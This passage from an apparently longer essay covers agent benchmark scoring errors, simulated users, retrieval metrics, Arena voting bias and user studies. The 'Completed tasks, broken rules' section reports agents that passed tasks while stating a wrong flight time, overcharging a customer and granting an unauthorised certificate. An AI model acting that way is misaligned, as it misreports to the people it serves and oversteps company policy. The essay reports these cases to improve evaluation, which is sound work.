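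| Benchmark | How it decides | Tasks | Verdicts at odds with experts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-Bench (retail) | Database state and checks on the agent's messages | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge looks for reference claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Code compares calls and the state of a simulator | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge grades the trajectory and answer | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
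| All | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

One τ²-Bench case shows how an agent can do everything right and fail. A customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of her other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent told her $708. It made all five expected calls, and the final database was correct. But the benchmark searched its reply for "1628", a total that included flights she was cancelling, and marked the task as a failure. (The audit files this case under retail although it concerns flights, so its own records may contain mistakes.)

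In another case, a customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred him to a human without calling the return tool. The database stayed the same, nothing in the scoring rules required a return, and the agent passed.

Of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-Bench, eight failed a good trajectory and three passed a bad one. These errors partly cancelled out, leaving the official score too low by five tasks, or about 4.5 percentage points. They don't cancel out for a developer who reads individual failures to decide what to fix. In a set of 50 BFCL tasks, the benchmark attributed 20 of the 25 failures to a mismatch in the simulator's final state. Some of these mismatches arose because the agent left out a required action, but others came from punctuation or fields unrelated to the request.

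The overall figure of 18.5% needs some caution. Vaghasiya and colleagues write that annotators inspected "each flagged instance", but don't explain why instances were flagged. If they were flagged because the verdicts looked suspicious, the error rates would be too high. This is unlikely to have affected LiveMCPBench much, since a full run has 95 tasks, or τ²-Bench, which has 114 retail tasks. The rates for the other two benchmarks are less certain. Each benchmark's rate also comes from a single agent, either Kimi-K2.6 or MiniMax-M2.7, and another agent might expose different faults in the scoring. The review took 89 hours of experts' time, or 10.8 minutes per task. If all three experts read every trajectory, each spent less than four minutes on it on average.

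LiveMCPBench scores also varied widely between runs. Across 23 full runs with the same setup, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If two agents each ran the benchmark once, their scores would have to differ by about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Some of the variation comes from the agent, which doesn't behave the same way every time. The judge adds further variation because it writes a new list of key points for each task on every run, and so may grade the same behaviour by different criteria. Grading one fixed set of trajectories repeatedly would show how much of the variation comes from the judge, but the researchers didn't do this.

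### Completed tasks, broken rules

Agent B's mistake also occurs in real tests. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench and looked more closely at the tasks they had passed. An LLM judge answered six questions about each trajectory:

- Did the agent's actions follow the company's policy?
- Did it describe that policy accurately?
- Did it really do what it said it had done?
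- Did it report prices, dates and other data accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

In their stricter score, a success counts only if all six answers are yes.

| Model | Retail: success | Retail: strict | Airline: success | Airline: strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
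| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes broke at least one rule, depending on the model and the type of task. The ranking changed too, with Mistral falling from second place to last on retail tasks.

In one case that counted as a success, a customer wanted to move to a cheaper flight the next day. The agent booked the correct flights with the correct arguments, and the database matched, but it told him that his connecting flight left at 5 PM when its own data showed 11 PM. In another case that counted as a success, a customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade and the agent charged him $209.

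Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge flagged and confirmed about 95% of the flags. This shows that few of the flags were wrong, but not how many violations the judge missed. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models under test, so it may have been lenient with its own trajectories.

The strict score also treats all violations as equally serious, so an unnecessary transfer to a human counts as much as the $209 charge. Some violations favour the customer. For example, one agent offered a $100 certificate to someone who wasn't entitled to it. The share of successes that harmed a user is therefore probably well below 78%, even for the worst model. A company would still want to know about the certificate, because it would have to honour or withdraw it.

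### Simulated users

Benchmarks that test an agent in conversation usually have another language model play the customer, and the choice of that model affects the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested the same agent, based on GPT-5.5, on 375 tasks with seven different simulated users. The agent's mean score ranged from .644 to .796. On airline tasks alone, it ranged from .640 to .920.

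The lowest mean came from GPT-5.4-mini, and the other six means ranged from .720 to .796. Each task ran only once with each simulator, so chance may explain some of the smaller gaps. Even so, a team that switched simulators between two releases could easily mistake the effect of the switch for a change in its product.

Jain and Sandhu also found that the simulators had not followed their instructions in 24.4% of successful conversations. Most often, the simulated user gave information before the agent asked for it. This hardly changed the success rate, but it can change a tool score, because the agent made about one fewer tool call on average in successful conversations. These results depend on criteria that Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote and applied, and only one person audited a sample.

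Real people are often harder for agents to serve than simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When asked for identification, one person typed only a name and a ZIP code, and the conversation took eight turns. The simulator on the same task wrote polite full sentences and finished in three turns.

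The participants also said that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench had marked as failures were successful. They were acting out a task and may not have noticed a broken policy or a wrong database entry, so the benchmark wasn't necessarily wrong each time. But the result shows that τ-bench's scores are a poor guide to how customers think a conversation went.

Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated users can both understate and overstate an agent's success with real people. They grouped 18 retail tasks by how often an agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, then gave the tasks to real people. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Part of the first gap is expected, because an agent can fail five times in a row by chance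 on a task it sometimes completes.

The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were further from those for African American Vernacular English speakers. An employer that tested its leave assistant only with simulated staff could miss such a difference among its employees.

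### Scoring calls, completion and outcome separately

Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend replacing the single verdict with three, for tool invocation, task completion and outcome. For the leave assistant, HR could define them as follows:

- *Invocation:* every call uses a real tool with valid arguments, and the assistant files nothing before the employee confirms the dates.
- *Completion:* the assistant does everything the employee asked for.
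- *Outcome:* the HR system contains the right request and no other changes.

Agent A passes all three, provided HR doesn't require the two unnecessary look-ups. An assistant that claims to have booked the days without calling the filing tool fails on completion and outcome, so a developer can see where to start. But Agent B also passes all three, because it booked the days the employee asked for and its mistake was in something she hadn't asked about. Catching that mistake requires another check, like those Cao and colleagues used, on whether the assistant's statements match the handbook and the employee's records.

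Code can do most of this scoring, leaving only the messages to an LLM judge. Anthropic's example test for a refund agent divides the scoring this way. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund went through and that the conversation took at most ten turns. A judge then decides whether the agent explained the result clearly and based what it said on the company's policy.

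Vaghasiya and colleagues built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, on similar lines. Its LLM judge can't overrule a failed check on the final state. On 70 tasks with six models, the benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' 95.5% of the time, and it was too strict in every disagreement. This is encouraging, but the tasks were fairly easy for most of the models. The experts passed 87% of the trajectories, so passing every trajectory would have matched their verdicts 87% of the time. Vaghasiya and colleagues also had an interest in the comparison, since they were proposing to replace the benchmarks they had criticised. They acknowledge that the tasks and models differed too much for a controlled ranking.

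Each of these scores can be high while many employees don't get a fully correct result, as with the separate scores for routing and answers. HR therefore has to count the trajectories that pass every check, and use the separate scores to find out why the others failed.

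## Scoring retrieval

The leave assistant can call the handbook search with the right topic and still get the wrong passages. Teams usually measure retrieval quality with metrics developed for search engines.

### The standard metrics

Suppose the search returns five passages for the carry-over question, and HR has already marked which passages in the handbook are relevant to it.

Precision is then the share of the five that are relevant, and recall is the share of the handbook's relevant passages that are among the five. Two other common metrics depend on the order of the passages:

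- *Reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage.
- *nDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives credit for every relevant passage, but less credit the further down the list it comes.

For the top k passages, the formula for nDCG is

DCG = Σ (2^relᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / IDCG

where relᵢ is the relevance grade of the passage at position i (for instance 0 for irrelevant, 1 for relevant and 2 for highly relevant), and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible ordering.

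If the handbook has only one relevant passage, with a grade of 1, the scores depend on its position as follows:

| Position | Precision | Recall | Reciprocal rank | nDCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

Reciprocal rank and nDCG fall as the relevant passage moves down the ranking because they are designed for a person who reads a results page from the top and may stop early, but a language model receives all five passages at once.

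All four metrics also ignore what the irrelevant passages contain. The scores would be the same whether the other four passages were about parking, expenses, the canteen and the dress code, or about last year's carry-over rule, the rule for the Dublin office, the rule for unused overtime and a proposal that the company rejected. But the assistant is much more likely to give the wrong number of days in the second case.

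### Misleading neighbours

Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*. They first measured how misleading each irrelevant passage was by giving a model only that passage and the question, and telling it to say so if it couldn't answer. The passage's *distracting effect* is the probability that the model answers anyway. They then gave six models one relevant passage with four irrelevant ones, which were either all weak distractors (below 0.2) or all hard ones (above 0.8).

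With hard distractors, accuracy fell by 5 to 9 percentage points across the six models, while the standard metrics stayed the same. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest, went from 90.3% to 83.5%. These were open models from 2024 and early 2025, so today's leading models may be harder to mislead. But better search doesn't remove the problem. Trappolini and colleagues cite evidence that irrelevant passages from strong retrieval systems do more harm than those from weak ones, presumably because they look more like an answer.

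Their alternative metric, UDCG (Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain), takes points away for distraction. The utility of passage p for question q is

u(q, p) = R(q, p) × (1 − P(no answer | q, p))

where R is 1 if the passage is relevant and −1 if it isn't. A relevant passage therefore scores close to 1 if the model can use it, and an irrelevant one scores close to −1 if it tempts the model to answer. For k passages,

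UDCG = σ( (1/k) Σ uᵢ⁺ + (γ/k) Σ uᵢ⁻ )

Here uᵢ⁺ is the utility if it is positive and zero otherwise, uᵢ⁻ is the utility if it is negative and zero otherwise, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The weight γ sets how much distraction counts, and a value of 1/3 worked well in the experiments.

If the carry-over passage has a utility of 0.9, UDCG is 0.538 with four harmless neighbours at −0.1 each and 0.485 with four misleading ones at −0.9 each. The difference looks small because, with γ at 1/3, every possible score lies between 0.42 and 0.73. UDCG is useful for comparing sets of passages, but a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the answers will be right.

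To test UDCG, Trappolini and colleagues made ten different sets of five passages for each question and had a model answer the question using each set. They ranked the sets by the model's response, with correct answers first, then refusals, then wrong answers, and checked how well each metric reproduced that ranking. They report that UDCG improved the correlation by 36%, or ten points, compared with nDCG. However, the average correlation across all six models and five datasets was 0.54 for nDCG and 0.64 for UDCG, an increase of ten points but only 18%.

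Plain precision averaged 0.58, so about a third of the improvement over nDCG comes from ignoring the order of the passages. Adding a learned weight for each position to UDCG barely improved it. In a separate test, one model did worse when the relevant passage was in the middle of the list, but position seems to matter little in ordinary use.

Filtering out distractors reduces wrong answers more than it increases correct ones. When Trappolini and colleagues picked the five best passages for each question by utility instead of by relevance alone, Llama 70B's correct answers rose from 78.4% to 80.2%, its wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0%, and it declined to answer more often. HR would probably welcome that change, since an employee who is told "I can't find this, please ask HR" is better off than one who plans her holiday around the wrong rule.

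UDCG needs the model's output probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It also assumes that a relevant passage never leads to a wrong answer. Trappolini and colleagues saw no exceptions in early experiments, but their questions had short, checkable answers. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) gives an example of a relevant passage that did harm. Without any passages, a model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar as the player with the most NBA MVP awards. It no longer did so after reading a passage about a player who won the award "a record six times", because the passage left out his name.

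The assumption is even less safe when people disagree about the answer. The bereavement clause is clearly relevant to the employee's question about his grandmother. If the assistant reads it and confidently says "yes, five days", UDCG gives the clause a high utility, even though one of the two HR specialists thinks the answer is wrong.

### Covering everything the answer needs

Many questions need more than one fact. Suppose an employee asks what happens to her unused holiday if she starts parental leave in January. She needs to know the five-day limit, the 31 March deadline and, in this made-up handbook, a rule that extends the deadline for new parents. If the search returns five passages that all state the five-day limit, all are relevant, so precision is 1, but two of the three facts are missing.

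Researchers call such facts *nuggets*. *Subtopic recall* is the share of the necessary nuggets that appear in at least one retrieved passage. In this case it is 1/3. Another coverage metric, *α-nDCG*, works like nDCG but gives less credit for a nugget that an earlier passage contained.

In *Beyond Relevance* (2026), Samuel, Yates and colleagues tested whether these metrics predict how many of the nuggets appear in the answer with a citation to a supporting document. They ran each of five search methods alone and with each of two *rerankers*, models that reorder the first results. They connected the resulting 15 retrieval set-ups to four pipelines for writing answers. The simplest searched once and then wrote, while the most complex looked for gaps in what it had found and searched again. They used two benchmarks, one with 19 detailed requests for reports based on Chinese, Persian and Russian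 news and the other with 55 shorter questions.

For the report requests, the correlations with answer coverage were:

| Pipeline | α-nDCG, by request | Relevance nDCG, by request | α-nDCG, set-up averages | Relevance nDCG, set-up averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One search | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Three searches | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Ten searches | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
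| Repeated searches to fill gaps | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

On individual requests, coverage predicted the answers moderately well, while ordinary relevance hardly predicted them. The difference was smaller for shorter questions, where one good document is often enough.

Samuel and colleagues conclude that coverage metrics are the better proxy. Their evidence is strong for individual requests but weaker for choosing a search engine. When they averaged each set-up's scores over all 19 requests, relevance did as well as α-nDCG in two of the four pipelines. With only 15 set-ups, a correlation below about 0.51 could easily be due to chance. Only the pipeline with a single search had a correlation above that.

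Repeated searching weakened the connection between retrieval quality and answer quality without making the answers better overall. With plain keyword search, the weakest method, the iterative pipeline covered 49% of the nuggets and the simple one 45%. With a strong combination of three search methods and a reranker, the iterative pipeline covered 55% and the simple one 61%. The extra searches partly made up for bad retrieval, but improving retrieval helped the simple pipeline far more.

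The correlation even reversed in a test with videos. Set-ups that found more of the necessary information led to articles that covered slightly less of it but were more accurate. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model already had information about the events, which were major news from 2015 to 2023, and used the videos mainly to check facts. Similarly, if the leave assistant has learned a lot about leave policies in general, it might give a complete answer that describes another company's rules.

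### How the two findings fit together

Trappolini and colleagues found that the usual metrics did not reflect large changes in accuracy, while Samuel and colleagues found that retrieval scores can predict answer quality. These results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. In the distractor experiment, the passage with the answer was always included, so coverage was constant and any change in accuracy came from the other passages. In the coverage experiment, the set-ups differed in how much of the necessary information they retrieved. A pipeline can't cite a document it never retrieved, so a search that misses half the nuggets limits what the answer can contain.

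The two studies also scored answers differently. Samuel and colleagues counted the nuggets an answer contained but did not deduct marks for errors. If the assistant gave all three facts about parental leave but also included last year's limit, it would still get full marks for coverage. Their results would therefore show little of the harm that distractors do.

For the leave assistant, HR would need to check that the retrieved passages contain every necessary fact and that none of them could lead to a wrong answer. An outdated handbook in the search index is a problem no matter how high recall is.

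*Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2025) provides further evidence that relevance limits answer quality. The study compared nDCG with how much the retrieved passages improved the model's answer over its answer without any. The correlation was positive but small, and it shrank as more passages were added. Some highly relevant sets of passages helped very little, but no set with low relevance helped a lot. The better of the two search methods also produced better answers on average, so the choice of search method still matters despite the weak correlation across questions.

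### Better answers with a lower nDCG

A system can improve its answers while its nDCG falls. In *Less is More for RAG*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrieved five passages for each of 2,724 questions that people had typed into a search engine. They tried seven ways of ordering or filtering the passages and had the same small model answer each time. They scored the answers with an F1 based on the words shared with a reference answer.

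Their own method, Information Gain Pruning, measures how uncertain the model is about each next word, first without any passage and then with one. It drops the passage unless reading it reduces the uncertainty by a set amount. These are the results for the original order, a standard reranker and the stricter version of pruning:

| Method | nDCG, one passage | Answer F1, one passage | nDCG, up to five | Answer F1, up to five |
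| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original order | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
| Reranker | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| Strict pruning | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.268 |

Pruning had the lowest nDCG of the seven methods but produced the best answers. Song and colleagues conclude that relevance is an unreliable proxy for answer quality, and that the two can be negatively correlated when the model gets several passages.

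nDCG matched answer quality better than this conclusion suggests when the model received only the top passage. Five of the seven methods only changed the order of the passages, and ranking these five by nDCG gave almost the same order as ranking them by answer score, with one adjacent pair swapped. When the model received all five passages, every reordering method gave it the same text in a different sequence. The reranker raised nDCG by almost a quarter, but the answers stayed about as good as before because the model received no new text. So nDCG was a reasonable guide to which passage to show, but a poor guide to how to order a fixed set or whether leaving some passages out would improve the answers.

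The relevance labels in this test also look incomplete. An nDCG of 0.052 with one passage means the top result was labelled relevant for only about 5% of questions, yet the answers were often at least partly right. The search may have found good passages that nobody had labelled, or the model may have answered from its training data.

Pruning by uncertainty can keep passages that mislead the assistant. Last year's handbook states its carry-over limit as plainly as this year's, so reading it would make the assistant more certain of the wrong number. Song and colleagues' method avoids the work of labelling passages for relevance, but it cannot distinguish a useful passage from a persuasive one.

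### Ratings from a company's own assistant

Most of these experiments used public questions and automatic scoring, but *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared metrics with human ratings at the French telecoms company Orange. Employees wrote 96 questions about 479 internal documents and marked the words that contained each answer. Two evaluators then rated the system's replies from 1 to 5. They gave an unnecessary "I don't know" a 3 and a factually wrong reply a 2. The correlation between the two evaluators' ratings was 0.85.

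How the company counted a successful retrieval greatly affected how closely the score tracked the ratings. Recall by document, which counts a document as found if the system retrieves any passage from it, correlated at only 0.05 with the ratings. Recall by word, the share of the marked words that the system retrieved, correlated at 0.35. This makes sense because some documents ran to 14,000 words, so a passage from the right document could be many pages from the answer. Given the sampling error with 96 questions, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.51.

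*Claim recall*, which uses a language model to check whether the retrieved passages support the claims in the reference answer, did much better, at nearly 0.7. Brabant doubts that retrieval quality explains all of this correlation. Easy questions tend to get good replies, so a metric that measured only question difficulty would also correlate with the ratings. It couldn't distinguish two systems, because it would give both the same score on every question.

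The experiment can't separate these explanations because it tested only one system. Brabant recommends including at least two and comparing their replies to the same question, so that the question's difficulty cancels out. For the leave assistant, HR could run two versions of the search and check whether the version with the higher claim recall on a question also gets the better rating for its reply. (Whether a proxy predicts what users experience needs wider tests than this.)

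### Earlier experiments with search engines

Researchers had a similar dispute over search engines long before RAG. They usually tested a search engine in *batch* mode, running a fixed list of queries and scoring the results against relevance labels, with no searcher involved. In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) asked whether improvements in these scores helped real users.

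The researchers first looked for a better way to weight the words in a query. On 14 topics from earlier competitions, the best method raised *average precision*, a score that rewards ranking all the relevant documents near the top, by 81%, from 0.213 to 0.385. They then had 12 librarians and 12 graduate students use the old and new systems on six new topics. The searchers had twenty minutes per topic to find as many examples as they could of something, such as countries that import Cuban sugar. They found 33% of the known examples with the old system and 39% with the new one. This relative gain of 18% was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the Cuban sugar topic.

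Hersh and colleagues concluded that the improvement in batch scores had not carried over to real users. But when they repeated the batch test on the six new topics, the gain was only 17.6%, almost the same as the searchers' gain. This shows how much a batch score can depend on the questions. A team that tests its retrieval on last year's queries could see an 81% improvement when its current users would get something closer to 18%. The experiment doesn't show that batch scores and user results disagreed, and it was too small to show whether people benefited.

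Hersh and colleagues repeated the comparison with a question-answering task in *Further Analysis of Whether Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results* (2000), and Turpin and Hersh looked for the cause in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results* (2001). Slides by the search researcher Falk Scholer (2012) list this work among several studies in which one system was significantly better in batch tests but people did equally well with both. Some other experiments found a strong correlation between average precision and searchers' success, and others found that people's productivity differed only between very bad and very good systems.

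Some of the conflict probably comes from mismatched metrics. Average precision rewards a system for finding every relevant document, which doesn't help someone who needs a single answer. People also adapt to worse search engines. Searchers who used a deliberately worsened one changed how they searched and were as successful as those with the normal one.

An employee using the leave assistant has less opportunity to adapt than someone looking at a list of results, who can skip last year's handbook or try other words. The employee sees only the finished reply and may not realise that anything is missing. An iterative pipeline partly compensates by searching again. That may be why retrieval scores predicted the quality of its answers so poorly, much as they had failed to predict how well persistent searchers would do.

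### A correct answer that doesn't help

Suppose the assistant retrieves every necessary passage and no misleading ones, and replies: "Accrued entitlement not exceeding five days may be carried forward under 7.3(b), to be exhausted by 31 March." An employee with three unused days may not understand that this covers her. She may understand it but not trust it, because a colleague carried over eight days last year, and email HR anyway. Or she may believe it and then find that her manager has blocked all leave until April. Precision, recall, nDCG, UDCG and the coverage of the answer are the same in all three cases.

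Brabant's human ratings would probably not reveal these problems either, because the evaluators were specialists in language technology who judged whether a reply was factual, relevant and suitably detailed, but were not trying to use it for anything. Hersh and colleagues' experiment was small, but it measured what people achieved with the system. The newer retrieval studies do not measure what happens after the model has written its answer.

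## Measuring what users experience

After the leave assistant replies, HR can find out what happens by asking employees, watching them, or checking whether they got their leave. The quick methods mostly measure how useful employees thought the reply was. Measuring how much it helped them takes longer and usually costs more.

### Thumbs and surveys

A thumbs-up button is easy to add and ties each rating to a particular reply, so a developer can read what an unhappy employee saw. But few people click, and those who do aren't a random sample. Suppose the assistant helps 800 of 1,000 employees. If 2% of the people it helped click thumbs up and 10% of the others click thumbs down, HR gets 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, an approval rate of 44%. If a designer then makes the button larger and satisfied employees click twice as often, approval rises to 62%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

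HR can therefore trust a trend in approval only while people's clicking habits stay the same. The 20 thumbs-down conversations are still worth reading because developers can see real failures in them.

A survey can reach people who never click, provided HR picks the recipients at random and follows up with those who don't answer. It can also go out after the employee has acted on the reply. The wording matters a lot. If asked "How satisfied were you?", an employee who correctly learned that she can't carry over eight days may give a perfect reply a low score because she dislikes the policy. She knows whether she also had to contact HR, so that is a better question. Asking how much time the assistant saved is much riskier, because she has to guess how long the task would have taken without it.

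### Preference votes

A preference vote is a pairwise comparison made by a user. The best-known collection of votes comes from Arena (earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a public website where two anonymous models answer each visitor's prompt. Arena turns the votes into a leaderboard with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each AI model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β_B − β_A))

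On the usual published scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of votes.

These votes come from real people with questions of their own, which is a big advantage over a fixed test. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. If two replies give an employee different limits on carry-over days, she may not be able to tell which is right when she votes.

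*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses 115,396 Arena votes, cast in mid-2024 and mid-2025, to estimate what voters value. A language model scored the factual accuracy of every response from 0 to 10. Between two responses that were otherwise alike, a typical voter preferred one scoring 10 to one scoring 7 only 57% of the time. The figure was 73% for a 7 against a 3. A response one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time, so extra length could outweigh a moderate loss of accuracy.

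Accuracy still had the largest effect overall, mainly because voters voted against very inaccurate responses. The LLM judge may have misgraded some moderately accurate responses, which would make voters seem to care less about accuracy than they did.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025), another analysis of Arena votes, found that structured formatting and verbosity were more strongly linked with winning than factual correctness was. Confident statements were also linked with winning, and admitting uncertainty with losing. This is a problem for the question about bereavement leave for a grandmother, where the most accurate reply is that the handbook doesn't settle the matter. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

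Some voters may not read closely. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar site run by the French government, warns that people may judge answers by length, tone or formatting, and may prefer whichever model replies faster.

### Correcting votes for style

Arena's researchers tried to separate style from content by adding style to the formula. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated

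P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β_B − β_A − γ · Δ))

where Δ holds the differences between the two responses in length, headers, bold text and lists, and γ is the weight of each. The β values then rank the models as if their responses had the same style. Length mattered most. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later added emoji and emotional tone.

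Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied a broader version to about 127,000 votes from the French site. With the other features and the model's identity held constant, a response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, equivalent to winning 53% of otherwise even contests. A more varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%. These effects are small for a single vote, but they add up when a model uses the same style in every response. The full correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, the site's own correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

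The corrected ranking may not be better. Like HealthBench's length adjustment, the formula penalises useful detail as much as padding. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Across 38 models, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw votes, 0.70 after a correction for formatting alone and 0.64 after the full correction. The first two figures are too close to tell apart. The comparison can't show which ranking is better, because the index doesn't measure whether people could use the responses.

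An experiment could help show whether bold text makes a reply better. HR could show employees the same reply with or without bold text, then ask them for the deadline. If the bold version gets more votes and also helps people find the deadline, the bold text is part of what makes the reply good.

A leaderboard also averages over people who want different things. In Fradkin and colleagues' estimates, a response with a table beat an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, yet 42% of users preferred the one without. They then simulated a service that chose among ten models' responses. The response chosen for the average user beat the best single model's response 54% of the time, while the response chosen for each user's tastes beat it 65% of the time. The personalised choices came from models with lower benchmark scores on average. No real users voted on these choices. The analysis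 also treats every vote as coming from a different person, so some of the apparent differences between people may be one person's changing needs.

### Private testing on leaderboards

A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score owes some of that score to luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on evidence from 2 million Arena contests. Arena let companies test unreleased models privately, and Meta had 27 on the site in the period before it released Llama 4. To show how much scores could vary, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

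LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. It also rejected a simulation in which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen how much the variants differed. Elsewhere, *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 50 points from twenty variants. LMArena calculated that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

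These figures can be reconciled by estimating how much luck adds to the best score. If all the variants are equally good, the best of 27 scores will be about two standard errors too high on average, and the best of 50 about 2.25. The duplicate model's scores had standard errors of about 11 points, so picking the best of 27 such scores would add roughly 21 points. LMArena's figure of 11 points implies a standard error of about five, which is plausible with more votes. Luck therefore probably adds far less than 100 points, but it can still be enough to move a model past several close rivals.

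New votes correct for a lucky score, but private tests also let a company find the variant that voters like best, and that advantage lasts whether or not the variant is more useful. LMArena described the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison also complained that LMArena's first reply to the paper had skipped over the cherry-picking. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. By April 2026, Arena required companies to confirm in writing that the model they tested was identical to the one they would release.

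Outsiders usually don't know how many variants of a model a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many there could have been before a published lead stopped being convincing. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so in their examples 27 variants increased the lead needed only as much as 5 to 19 independent attempts would. They also found that 391 of 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by benchmark accuracy instead of votes, had gaps too small to be convincing even without any hidden variants. A buyer choosing between neighbours on a leaderboard would do better to test both on her own users' questions.

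### Rephrasing, leaving and thinking aloud

Behaviour can be measured even when users give no feedback. The logs record whether an employee rephrased her question, left, or accepted the offer to file a request. But most of these events have at least two explanations. For example, an employee who leaves after one reply may have found her answer or given up.

HR can find out how often each explanation applies by contacting a sample of employees. Suppose 300 of 1,000 employees rephrased their question and 700 left after the first reply. HR phones 50 people from each group, and 35 of those who rephrased and 10 of those who left say the assistant hadn't helped. Scaled up, that makes an estimated 210 failures in the first group and 140 in the second, or 350 in total. The number of rephrasings is close to that total only by coincidence, because 40% of the failures were among people who left. HR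 should repeat the calls after any big change to the assistant, since the proportions may shift.

In a *think-aloud session*, a person says what she is thinking while she uses the assistant, and a researcher watches without helping. This can show that she read "to be exhausted by 31 March" as a deadline for applying, which would not appear in any log. A few sessions are enough to find common problems. If a problem affects 30% of employees, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five participants will run into it. For a problem that affects 5%, the chance is 23%. HR can't estimate how common a problem is from five people. Someone who knows a researcher is watching may also read more carefully than she would at her desk.

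### A medical trial with 1,298 people

A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure user benefit. Researchers randomly decide who gets the system, then compare how well the two groups do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the right service for each. The five options ran from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant then received up to two scenarios, chose a service and named the conditions behind the choice. Three groups talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.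 Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one during a conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
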